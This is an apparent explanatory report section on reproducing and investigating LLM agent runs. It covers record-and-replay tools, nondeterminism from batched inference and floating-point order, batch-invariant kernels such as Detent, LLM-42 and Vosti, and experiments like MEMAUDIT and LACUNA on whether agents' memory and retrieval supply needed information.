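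On the data job, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, repeated its decision on 84% of cases, used the same set of tools on 56% and called tools in the same order on 26%. In one case, which involved a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in the decision to quarantine the record. In the first run, the model checked earlier fixes twice and called a tool that escalates the problem to a human. In the other two, it checked three times and never called that tool. A log of final decisions would make these runs look identical.

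A model's decision can also change while the order of its tools stays the same. On the alerts job, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B repeated its order of tools in 92% of cases but its decision in only 86%. When only the decision changes, the difference must lie in the tools' arguments or results, the model's final answer, or the software that read that answer.

When the software could not find a permitted decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs don't mark where this happened. The default for the data job was "quarantine", so some of the matching decisions on the negative price may have come from the software instead of the model, which makes the numbers somewhat less reliable.

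The number of runs also affects how often they all agree. Khatchadourian ran local models eight times per case and hosted models three times, so a direct comparison would favor the hosted models. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 \approx 73\%$, but eight runs will all agree only about 43% of the time.

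Khatchadourian did not measure agreement on arguments or results because the logs did not consistently include them. In the refund example, the runs differ only in their arguments and results.

### Identical outputs, different hidden state

A replay can match every printed result and still differ from the original run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147. In these runs, the agent had written code to operate AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that includes a phone, a music service and a payment service. Liu and Lu ran the archived code again, unchanged, in fresh copies of the apps, so the model's output came from the record while the tools ran live.

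A run passed if two fresh attempts both matched everything the original code printed, its changes to the databases, and the result of the benchmark's tests. With the settings declared for the original runs, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 passed.

Most of the 26-run gap came from the printed expiry time of a login token, a string that proves to an app that the user has logged in. This was the first mismatch in 25 runs. When Liu and Lu let the remaining code run, 24 of the 25 ended with the right database changes and the right verdict, and the other ran out of time. Such mismatches are not always safe to ignore, because a live model that read a different expiry time might have acted differently.

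In four other runs, the printed text and the verdict matched, but the phone app's database contained different rows. An investigator who checked only the tools' printed results would have accepted all four as accurate copies.

One run passed every check with both settings even though the two copies of the app differed. The agent had logged in 20 times but printed only the first token. The app issued 20 different tokens with the declared settings and the same token every time with the repeated resets. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. With the declared settings, the first token still worked, and the program used it to add a row to the playlist data. With the repeated resets, the app rejected it because the logout had canceled the only token. Copies that had matched on every check therefore behaved differently within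 a few more steps, as Moore's theory allows.

The authors tested only one old version of AppWorld and picked this run because it was instructive, so the study doesn't show how common such differences are. A smaller test on 12 tasks from another benchmark found none.

### What breaks playback

**Changed code or prompts.** If a developer edits one word of the system prompt, a tool that hashes whole requests won't match the first model call to its recording. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* advises users to delete a recording and make a new one when the agent's instructions change significantly. It also suggests trying many versions of an agent's configuration against one recording to save money. That can test whether the surrounding software still works, but the model gave the recorded answers under the old instructions, so they can't show how it would respond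 to new ones.

A tool that answers identical requests in recorded order can swap the answers to parallel calls. Suppose two sub-agents send the same request at the same moment, and the model answers "approve" to one and "reject" to the other. If their requests arrive in the opposite order on playback, each sub-agent gets the other's answer. To avoid this, a tool has to log which sub-agent sent each request as well as its contents. Chronicle does not capture parallel tool calls.

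**Unlogged reads from a memory store.** A proxy like agrepl's records network traffic, so it misses a notes file that the harness reads from its own disk. Suppose the shop corrects the note about Berg after the complaint, and an engineer plays the run back a week later. The harness now puts account 5082 into the prompt. A strict tool will stop at that prompt, which alerts the engineer that something has changed. A tool that checks only the name and number of calls will serve the old answer, "refund account 4417". The playback will then falsely show the model reading the correct account number and choosing the wrong one.

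Code that reads the computer's clock directly causes similar trouble. In the system in *The Log is the Agent*, such code passes in permissive mode but fails in strict mode. Strict mode also identifies the event at fault, which makes the missing input easier to find.

Playback has no side effects as long as every tool response comes from the log. If one tool runs live, the agent may repeat a real action, such as sending a customer's refund a second time.

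*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a technical report on an open-source recorder for agents, describes such limits in unusual detail. The recorder sorts any tool call it cannot serve by what the call might do, such as reading data, changing data or affecting an outside system. An operator has to permit each kind before it runs live. By default, playback ends with an error if the harness makes a call with no recorded response. It also does so if a recorded response is left over, which catches cases where the harness skipped a step.

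Seyedkazemi Ardebili does not claim that the system can reproduce a hosted model's output exactly. The mode named "exact" only reports whether the recording includes a fixed software environment and a seed for every call, and doesn't run anything. Playback reports unexpected network connections but does not block them. In permissive mode, it sends model requests of unsupported types to the real provider. At the default recording level, the log keeps only a fingerprint of some tool results, which can confirm that a result is unchanged but cannot recover it. If the recorder fails, the agent continues without it, so the log of a run that went badly wrong may also have gaps. The recorder notes such failures in a separate file. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's report contains no new experiments, so it describes how the tool should behave but does not measure how often playback succeeds.

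### AgentRR reuses experience

*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentRR, short for "Agent Record & Replay". AgentRR records how a person or an agent completed a task, summarizes the recording into an "experience", and uses it to guide an agent through similar tasks later. Despite the word "Replay", the new run need not copy the recorded one exactly, which is one way to handle an environment that has changed. A detailed experience might list exact clicks for a screen that hasn't changed, while a more general one describes the procedure and leaves the model to fill in the steps. Check functions test whether the new run stays within set limits.

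Suppose a user who booked a hotel in Lisbon in May wants one in Porto in June. Exact playback would repeat the Lisbon booking, whereas AgentRR is supposed to keep the procedure and change the city and dates. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Training*, a later paper from the same group, that AgentRR "does not rigidly reproduce previous actions". With templates written by people, their phone agents reused 77.3% of actions on average and finished up to nine times faster. These figures measure saved work, and a high reuse rate would not help anyone find out what happened in an earlier run. The agentrr package described above has almost the same name but does exact playback.

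If an agent has an experience store, investigators also need to log it. The agent's actions in June may depend on an experience it recorded in March, which makes that experience part of its internal state.

### Harness faults and model choices

Playback is good at finding faults in the software around the model, but a full playback, in which the log supplies every response, misses some of them. Each of Chronicle's six test incidents involves a tool that lacks a safety check. In one, the agent issues a refund with the order number as the amount, and the fix is a cap on refunds. A full playback never runs the refund tool's code, so the test returns the same bad refund whether or not the developer has added the cap. Chawla and Koul therefore take the model's first response from the log and run the tool live with the new code.

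They tested this by making 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Their method detected 51 of the changes, and full playback detected none. Of the 141 changes their method missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 altered details that the test was designed to ignore, such as a status label, and the tools still blocked the unsafe action. They wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, and each agent has only three steps, so the results are better evidence that the method works in principle than of how well it would work on a large system.

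In both versions of the test, the model's recorded instruction is fixed, so playback would be the same if a person had typed it or a random text generator had produced it. A successful playback is therefore equally consistent with every explanation of the model's choice. For Anna Berg's refund, playback from a complete log can confirm that the harness put the note about account 4417 into the prompt and passed the model's instruction to the payment system unaltered. Testing whether the note made a difference to the model's choice requires resampling.

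## Experiments on re-running the model exactly

Re-execution runs the model live instead of serving its recorded answers. On most servers, the same prompt doesn't give the same text every time, even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token and makes no random draws. The text varies because the scores change slightly from one run to the next.

### The order of addition

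Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add a list of numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by Horace He from September 2025, gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

On the left, rounding removes the 0.1 when the computer adds it to the huge number. On the right, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. In another of the article's demonstrations, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals.

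A language model computes each token's score by adding up many long lists of numbers. The rounding errors are normally too small to matter, but they can change which of two tokens scores higher when the scores are close. Suppose the refund agent's next token determines whether it pays account 4417 or account 5082, and the computer keeps three significant digits. The score for 5082 is 10.1. The score for 4417 is the sum of eight numbers: 10.0 and seven copies of 0.04.

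If the computer adds the eight numbers one at a time, it rounds 10.04 back to 10.0 at every step. The total is 10.0, and the model picks 5082. If the computer adds the first four and the last four separately, it gets 10.0 and 0.16. Their sum, 10.16, rounds to 10.2, and the model picks 4417.

### From server load to a different answer

A common explanation for the changing scores is parallel hardware. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, divides a sum among many cores. If each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on the order in which the cores finish. Some GPU operations work this way, using an instruction called an atomic add.

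Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation incomplete. Computing a language model's next-token scores typically involves no atomic adds, because programmers have found other ways to combine the cores' results in a fixed order. In one test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and produced the same bits every time, even though it rounded numbers and used many cores at once.

The article traces the problem to batching instead. Servers process several users' requests together because this is faster, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects which *kernel* the server uses and with what settings. A kernel is a small GPU program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and two kernels may add the same numbers in different orders.

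*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, on a GPU with two cores. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum to use both cores, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four requests, each core can take whole requests, and the same sum becomes $((a+b)+c)+d$.

The number of other customers can change how Anna Berg's sum rounds, even though their messages never enter it. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. *Batch invariance*, which means that a request gets the same output bits whatever other requests the server processes with it, would prevent this.

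For most tokens, the model's top candidate is well ahead of the second. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server that received six requests per second. The two versions of each 512-token answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But once a token differed, the texts diverged quickly, and in most pairs the next difference came almost immediately.

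### 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct versions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model began to name Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The other differences came later. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

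The team measured the slowdown separately, using a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with about 100 tokens each. A first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42, about 62% longer than the standard software. The team said it had not put much effort into making the new kernels fast.

### How the three operations became batch-invariant

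Most operations in a language model handle each number separately, so the order of addition doesn't affect their results. The team had to change the three operations that add up long lists of numbers.

**RMSNorm** rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. For a list $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and learned weights $w_i$, it computes

$$y_i = \frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

The order of addition matters in the sum of squares. With a large batch, each core can take a whole token and add its squares in a fixed order. If the batch is too small to keep every core busy, a fast kernel splits each token's sum among several cores, which changes the order. The simplest fix is never to split the sum, which makes small batches slower. Another is to split it the same way at every batch size.

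**Matrix multiplication** fills a table in which every entry is a long sum of products. The GPU divides the table into tiles and gives each core a tile. If there are too few tiles to keep all the cores busy, a fast kernel also splits the sums, and it may switch to hardware instructions that add in a different order. The team used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes.

They estimated that this made matrix multiplication about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues found a much larger slowdown when they tested the same team's kernel on matrices from Llama 3.1 8B. It reached at most 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for the standard library. The slowdown evidently depends heavily on the hardware and the shape of the matrices.

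Attention, which lets each token draw on the earlier ones, was the hardest to fix because it sums over the tokens in the text. The server caches results for earlier tokens, and some kernels process the cached and new tokens separately. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a text has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. Processing them separately takes five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, while processing them together takes four, so the numbers are added in a different order. The team avoided this by putting the new tokens in the cache before the kernel starts.

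Long texts caused a second problem. A GPU may cut 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250 to use all its cores, but the number of pieces depends on how much other work it has. The team fixed the size of the pieces instead, so the same 1,000 tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

### Variation with a batch of one

Scores can also change when a request runs alone. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia H100 GPU with one request per batch. With the default attention kernel, three runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 produced three different texts. Profiling showed that the runs used a kernel from Nvidia's cuDNN library. Disabling both this kernel and a reduced-precision number format made the runs identical. The paper did not establish what inside the kernel caused the variation.

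Their data also include a real near-tie. At the 280th generated token, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, and a different token then had the highest score. This was the smallest change possible, because neighboring numbers of that size are 0.125 apart in the 16-bit format the model used.

This result limits Thinking Machines Lab's account but doesn't contradict it, because the account assumes kernels that give repeatable results at a fixed batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that such kernels are now usual. In its tests, repeated runs matched bit for bit when they used the same GPU model, software versions, number format, kernel variant and division of the model among GPUs. Operators still have to check the kernels they use.

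### How often decisions change

Different wording matters less to an investigator than a different decision. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DETENT* with GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They used SGLang, a popular engine (the software that batches requests and runs the model), with its standard settings and at temperature 0. They ran the problems eight at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once.

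Varying only the load changed the final answer to 33 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and to 16 for Llama 3.1 70B. The solution text changed far more often, on 790 and 484 problems respectively. Overall accuracy barely changed, staying between 93.7% and 94.0% for the Qwen model, so a benchmark score would have hidden nearly all the changed answers.

Qi and colleagues looked at requests for tool calls, which are closer to what agents do. When they changed the batch, the model produced a different call for two of 188 queries.

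When the temperature is above 0, rounding can change a token in a second way, even if the seed is fixed. Suppose the random number is 0.3100, and token A is selected whenever its probability is above that value. If rounding changes A's probability from 0.3101 to 0.3099, another token is selected. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that variation in the probabilities can significantly affect the text in this setting, and that models whose probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive to it.

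Agents make many decisions in a row, and each one affects the next prompt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. Across ten runs with the same setup at temperature 0, one agent based on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems. Runs throughout the study often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Some of the variation may have come from the tools rather than the model, since a test that times out in one run may finish in another.

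Some hosted models were much more consistent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports results for 20 questions, each run five times at temperature 0. The average number of different action sequences per question was 2.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, 1.4 for GPT-5, and 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, meaning that the last two took the same actions every time they were given the same question. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their text may still have differed between runs with identical actions.

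The study also found that its Gemini endpoint did not fully apply the temperature setting unless the request set a second sampling parameter. At a nominal temperature of 0.7, the model repeated its actions in more than 99% of runs. A log of the request would therefore have misled readers about the temperature the server was using.

Operators who run a small model themselves may already be able to repeat its runs exactly. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that place medical orders in a simulated hospital record system. On the researchers' own machines, runs that always took the top-scoring token were exactly reproducible. At a temperature of just 0.05, an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B placed different orders across five runs in 11 of the 21 tasks where it ordered anything.

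### A 100-step run

The 33 changed answers are 2.5% of the 1,319 problems. Suppose every step of an agent's run independently had a 2.5% chance of a changed decision. The chance that a re-execution of 100 steps makes all the same decisions would be

$$0.975^{100} \approx 0.08,$$

or about 8%.

The figure of 2.5% is borrowed from mathematics problems under three different loads, and an agent's steps could be more or less sensitive. Independence is also an assumption. In general, the chance of a complete match is

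$$\prod_{t=1}^{100} (1-p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the chance that step $t$ changes if all earlier steps have matched. These chances are unlikely to be equal. Some tasks contain many close decisions and others hardly any, and a server may stay equally busy for a whole run.

Suppose three quarters of tasks have no close decisions, and each step in the remaining quarter has a 10% chance of changing. The average chance per step is still 2.5%, but about 75% of the 100-step runs would now match completely. Measurements on single prompts are therefore of little use for predicting how often whole runs will match.

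An investigator can avoid much of the problem by re-running each step from its recorded prompt instead of letting the new run continue from its own output. One changed decision then doesn't affect the later tests. If each decision has a 2.5% chance of changing, an average of 97.5 of the 100 decisions would match, whether or not the steps are independent. The mismatches may also be useful, since they are likely to be the steps where the decision was close.

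### Cheaper ways to fix the order

The engines vLLM and SGLang now offer deterministic modes based on batch-invariant kernels, but these can slow down every request on the server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens per second with SGLang's standard settings. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Several research groups have since looked for ways to reduce this slowdown.

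**LLM-42** drafts a few dozen tokens with the fast kernels, then checks them by processing them again in a batch of fixed size, which makes the order of addition repeatable. If the second of three draft tokens fails the check, the system keeps the first, replaces the second with the token from the check, discards the third and continues from there. It also replaces the cached results from the draft, because small differences in them could affect later tokens. Only requests for repeatable output need the check.

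CoRun relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Many fast kernels treat every position in a batch alike when the batch size is fixed. CoRun therefore processes each prompt by itself, then generates tokens in a batch that always has 256 positions, filling empty ones with padding. It also ties the random-number generator to the request, so a seeded draw stays the same if the request changes position.

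**BlockLock** fixes the shape of the batch, including the number of requests and the length reserved for each prompt. The main version pads the front of every prompt to a fixed width. The other requests can change as long as they fit into the same shape. The guarantee does not cover a batch of a different size.

**Vosti** (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an engine as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampling state always get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both reach. The model and deployment must be the same, but the batch, the cache and how the engine splits a long prompt may differ.

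The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang did not always meet this standard. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every test. With Gemma 3 4B and one of its two attention kernels, it matched in only 193 of the 296 tests that changed the batch, and in none of the 90 that changed how the engine split the prompt. An operator who turns on such a mode should therefore test it with the model in question.

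Vosti matched in all 5,488 tests across seven models. Its developers also proved with software tools that its scheduling and caching leave the scores unchanged, and that its kernels perform the same operations in the same order in every batch. The proof assumes that the compiler and GPU work as described.

**Detent** keeps many of the fast kernels. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of these kernels are individually batch-invariant, and that results vary because the engine switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent analyzes the engine's selection rules, finds the few values through which the batch can influence the choice of kernel, and fixes them in advance. For Llama 3.1 70B, fixing six values was enough.

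The developers of each design reported its cost, but they used different comparisons:

| Design | Reported speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | 911 tokens per second with one of 11 requests protected, against 931 with none protected | Cannot reuse cached text across turns of a conversation |
| CoRun | 15–324% more output per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Wasteful when few requests are active |
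| BlockLock (fixed rows) | 5.4–6.9% more time than standard vLLM | Repeats need the same batch size and row width |
| Vosti | 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes at generating tokens | Slower than both engines' standard modes and SGLang's deterministic mode |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the standard engines' latency per output token | Needs retuning if the traffic changes |

In the same tests as Detent, the engines' own deterministic modes had 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard latency. Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with their own port of LLM-42. When 2% of live requests needed repeatable answers, LLM-42's median response time was 15–20% longer than Detent's. On a stored set of long documents, LLM-42 was slightly faster when at most 20% of requests needed repeatable answers. The slowdown from making every request repeatable matters most to an operator who wants to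 be able to repeat any request after an incident, and Detent had a clear advantage on that measure.

Xin and colleagues also measured how well a separate training program could recompute the probabilities of text that an engine had already written, as in forced re-execution. With standard settings, it matched the engine's probabilities bit for bit on only 1.0–47.7% of tokens, depending on the training step. It matched on every token when it used Detent's kernels and fixed values.

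### What a log must hold for exact re-execution

Xin and colleagues write a request's output as

$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B).$$

Each symbol stands for something that can change the output, so the formula also works as a checklist for a log.

| Symbol | Meaning | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Prompt | Every token the model received, including the provider's additions and earlier reasoning |
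| $s$ | Sampling seed | The seed, plus the temperature and other sampling settings the server actually applied |
| $M$ | Model | A fingerprint of the exact weights and model code, and the number format |
| $D$ | Deployment | GPU type, engine and library versions, attention kernel, and how many GPUs share the model |
| $T$ | Fixed kernel choices | The values that Detent or a similar system held constant |
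| $B$ | State of the batch | The other requests, the request's place among them, and how much of its prompt was already cached |

If the engine is batch-invariant, changing $B$ alone never changes $y$, so the log can leave out the last row of the table. Otherwise, the operator would have to record the state of the batch for every generated token, because requests join and leave the batch during generation. The investigator would also have to rebuild those batches to re-run the model exactly. BlockLock makes this easier because the investigator only needs a batch of the same shape and can fill it with unrelated text.

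The fixed choices $T$ belong in the log even if they never change while the server is running. Detent's developers had tuned it separately for the lightest load, so its solutions to the mathematics problems could differ between that load and the heavier ones. An investigator with the right model and the wrong $T$ could get a different answer and wrongly conclude that the log was false.

A re-run can be checked against a record of the original output. Qi and colleagues suggest saving the generated tokens together with either the top 20 scores at each step or a fingerprint of all the scores. Matching scores are much stronger evidence than matching text that the model did the same computation, because matching text shows only that it produced the same tokens.

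An agent's operator needs these entries for every model call, as well as the tool responses and other inputs that playback requires. A shop that uses a hosted model can record its own part of the prompt and the settings it requested. Only the provider can record the exact weights, the deployment and the batch, so the shop cannot re-run the refund decision exactly without the provider's help.

### An exact repeat of the refund

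Suppose the shop runs its own model, logs everything in the checklist and re-runs Anna Berg's refund 1,000 times, and the agent chooses account 4417 every time. This is good evidence that the log is complete, but it doesn't show why the model chose that account. Qin and colleagues write, "A consistently incorrect implementation can still be deterministic." They give the extreme example of an engine that gives every token a score of zero and always outputs the same token.

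An exact repeat can make the decision look firmer than it was. In the three-digit example, account 4417 won by 10.2 to 10.1 with one order of addition and lost by 10.0 to 10.1 with the other. Re-running the model with the original order would pick 4417 every time and would not show that a busier server might have led to the right refund. The recorded scores would show how close the decision was.

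Exact re-execution is still useful for explaining a decision because it rules out server load as the cause of any difference. If the investigator deletes the note about account 4417 and the agent picks 5082 instead, the deletion must have caused the change. But when two accounts are almost tied, deleting an irrelevant greeting might have the same effect. The investigator would also need to test various irrelevant edits and check whether deleting the note changes the choice much more reliably than those edits do.

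## Experiments on what agents remember, retrieve and use

Deleting the note about account 4417 tests whether that note caused the wrong refund. But the cause may also have been something the agent lacked. Suppose it had learned Anna Berg's real account number, 5082, in an earlier conversation. It could still have refunded account 4417 for any of these reasons:

- The agent never saved the number, or a later note overwrote it.
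- The notes contained the number, but the agent's search for "Berg" returned only the line about the other customer.
- The search returned the right line, but the harness cut the results short before adding them to the prompt.
- The line was in the prompt, but the model did not use it.

A log of customer messages and payments would look the same in all four cases. Investigators therefore must check separately whether the store contained the information, whether a search returned it, whether it reached the model, and whether it affected the action.

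Even a log of searches can leave the first two questions open. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, gives the example of a user who has a cat and makes a request about lilies, which are toxic to cats. The store contains a note about the cat, but the search misses it because it returns notes that resemble the query, and a note about a cat doesn't resemble a question about flowers. Searching for "does the user keep a cat?" would find the note, but the agent would send that query only if it had already thought of the danger. A log of the original query and its results would not show that the store held a relevant note.

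### Stored facts that a search misses

In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a memory store contains and what its search returns. They created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past, self-image and preferences. For each fact, they generated an everyday task in which the user could naturally reveal it. A separate model, which saw only the task, rejected or rewrote any task that itself revealed the fact.

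Agents with different memory systems then helped each user with all 31 tasks. Afterwards, a language model tried to reconstruct each fact, once from the agent's entire memory and once from the five items that the memory system's own search returned. Another model scored the reconstructions from 0 to 1.

| Memory system | Tasks completed | Score from entire store | Score from five retrieved items |
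|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | – |
| Every message, word for word | 99.9% | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 99.9% | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 99.9% | 0.613 | 0.473 |

The agent without memory completed as many tasks as the others, so success on a task is no evidence that an agent used its memory. The ranking also depends on how the model accesses the memory. The word-for-word store scored best when the model could read all of it, but A-Mem's search returned more useful items. A fifth system, Mem-T, wrote so much that its store didn't fit into the reading model's context, and an investigator could face the same problem.

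The scores for the entire stores depend on more than what the system saved. The word-for-word store kept everything the users wrote, yet it still fell 0.376 short of a perfect score. Some facts never came up in conversation. In other cases, the reading model failed to infer the fact, or the judge was too strict. When people checked 30 cases that the automatic analysis had attributed to memory, they confirmed in only 22 that the user had revealed the fact.

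Past events were the hardest facts to recover. Scores were 0.451 for past events and 0.759 for preferences in the word-for-word store, and 0.297 and 0.736 with five retrieved items. The hidden fact often included an event's consequence, and Ma and colleagues suggest that a system can save the event but lose its link to that consequence.

The users were synthetic, and their profiles were all from the United States. The search test also used a fixed query for each fact, so it shows what a search could return, not what the agent's searches returned while it was working. To answer the second question for a real run, an investigator needs the query the agent sent.

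### Removing a result on purpose

LACUNA, a test framework from Mehrotra and colleagues, controls exactly which information reaches the model. It generates tasks of 64 steps, in which each step may need the results of earlier ones:

$$A_t = \mathrm{op}\big(w_t, (A_r)_{r \in R_t}\big).$$

Here $w_t$ is the new input at step $t$, $R_t$ is the set of earlier steps whose results the model needs, and $\mathrm{op}$ is an operation such as addition. The program generates the inputs and dependencies in advance, so the correct answer to every step is known. In most of the tasks, the model is not told which results it needs until the step arrives.

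In the main tests, the harness sends a fresh request at every step. The request contains only the task's rule, the current input and a fixed number of the most recent results.

The agents perform six kinds of task. In *Stepwise Sum*, the agent adds a new number to two of its previous 16 answers at each step and keeps the last four digits. In *Store–Recall*, it alternates between storing a four-digit number and recalling an earlier one. In *Stepwise Maximum*, it finds the largest of several values at each step. The other three tasks are keeping a running maximum, keeping a list of the highest values, and looking up labeled numbers.

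The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. First they gave each model all the earlier results it needed. All four models scored perfectly on Store–Recall, but GPT-4.1 Mini scored 4% on Stepwise Sum. The researchers left it out of the memory analysis for that task to avoid blaming missing information for mistakes in arithmetic.

In one Stepwise Sum task, the harness kept only the last four answers, so answer 1 was gone when step 7 needed answers 1 and 5. The correct result was 6392. GPT-5.6 replied 3090 without mentioning a missing input. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the answers it still had, then submitted the same wrong number. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that answer 1 was missing before it continued. A log of the final answers would not show that an input was missing, and a log of the full replies would show it for only some of the models.

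### Putting the result back

To test whether missing information caused the errors, the researchers ran Store–Recall with only the last four results in the prompt. When a step required a number that was no longer in the prompt, the harness added nothing, the missing number, or an irrelevant number of the same length from the same task. Each version had 12 runs, three for each model.

All four models answered 100% of the affected steps correctly when the missing number was restored, and 0% when an irrelevant number was added instead. With nothing added, they averaged 11.3%.

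The paper attributes the 11.3% to lucky guesses, but a random four-digit guess would be right only once in 10,000 tries. The score was probably higher because recall steps copy earlier numbers, so the missing number may still have been in the prompt as the answer to a more recent recall step. A model that picked one of the visible numbers would then sometimes have been right. The irrelevant number probably lowered the score to zero because the models used it instead.

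A log can show that a number left the prompt at step 40 and that the model gave a wrong answer at step 41, but not whether the model would have answered correctly if the number had stayed. The restoration test checks this by using the same model at the same step and changing only the added number. The comparison with an irrelevant number also rules out the explanation that any extra text of that length would have helped.

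The order of events can itself be misleading. In all 27 Stepwise Sum runs with restricted memory, the first missing input coincided with the first error. In Stepwise Maximum the two did not coincide, because losing a value changes the answer only if it was the largest.

The 100% score on Store–Recall is partly due to the task's design, since the restored number is the answer. Stepwise Maximum is a better test because the model still has to compare the restored values. On Stepwise Maximum, three models averaged 64.2% over whole runs with nothing added, 71.4% with irrelevant values added, and 100% with the missing values restored.

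Another test shows that a large enough store can still lose what the agent needs. The store had room for all 16 answers that a later Stepwise Sum step might use, so it met the task's Execution Information Requirement. But it discarded the answers that had gone unused the longest, including some the agent later needed. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 93.4% when the harness restored the missing answers, but only to 44.4% when it supplied irrelevant ones instead.

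An investigator could run the same test on Anna Berg's refund, starting from the recorded prompt. One set of runs would add the line "Anna Berg: account 5082", another would add an unrelated line of the same length, and a third would add nothing.

### Errors inherited from earlier steps

A missing result can also cause errors long after the step that needed it. In one Stepwise Sum run, the harness kept 12 results instead of the required 16. The first error came at step 14. The model made 19 errors at steps with a missing input and 26 at steps where all the inputs were present but at least one was already wrong. It made no arithmetic errors.

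Each of those 26 steps, viewed alone, has a complete prompt and correct arithmetic. The researchers identified such steps by applying the task's rule to the agent's own earlier answers. If the result matched the submitted answer, the model had calculated correctly from a wrong number. Ordinary agent work rarely has a rule this exact, so tracing an inherited error takes more judgment.

LACUNA's tasks are artificial, and most settings used only three generated tasks per model. The results show how missing information affects an agent, but not how often agents in real use lose information they need.

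### A misleading gap in real runs

Mehrotra and colleagues also built VESTIGE, which analyzes logs of real software agents. It identifies from each log which files the agent read and changed, links each file read to later edits, and marks the files that a reference solution changed. The study covers 72,562 runs.

One comparison covered runs in which a clipped file view hid a line that the reference solution changed. In 2,405 runs the agent saw the line later, before editing the file, and 48.5% of these runs succeeded. In 1,187 runs it did not see the line before editing, and 35.8% succeeded. The gap of 12.7 percentage points seems to be an effect of the missing information.

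After the researchers accounted for differences between the tasks, they found no significant association. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose agents solve 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, whether or not they see the line. If 70% of the runs that saw the line were on easy tasks, their success rate would be

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 48\%.$$

If only 40% of the runs that missed the line were on easy tasks, their rate would be 36%. The gap would then be about as large as the real one, even though the line had made no difference.

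The comparison is still observational, even after adjusting for task difficulty, because the agent chose whether to look at the file again. Confusion might have both kept it from looking and made it fail.

VESTIGE did find that failed and successful runs differed in how agents returned to files. In 4,987 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, agents reread a file less often as more text accumulated after they last read it. For files that mattered to the solution, this decline was steeper in failed runs. Each doubling of the accumulated text reduced the rereading rate for these files by an additional 4.9%, relative to successful runs and to other files.

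This could mean that the agents lost track of important files. But the analysis can't distinguish an agent that lost track of a file from one that still had the contents available or one pursuing a different solution. The OpenHands logs, which make up most of the data, also lack the full prompt for each model call, so they don't show what the model could see when it decided not to look at a file again.

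### When memory reaches the model

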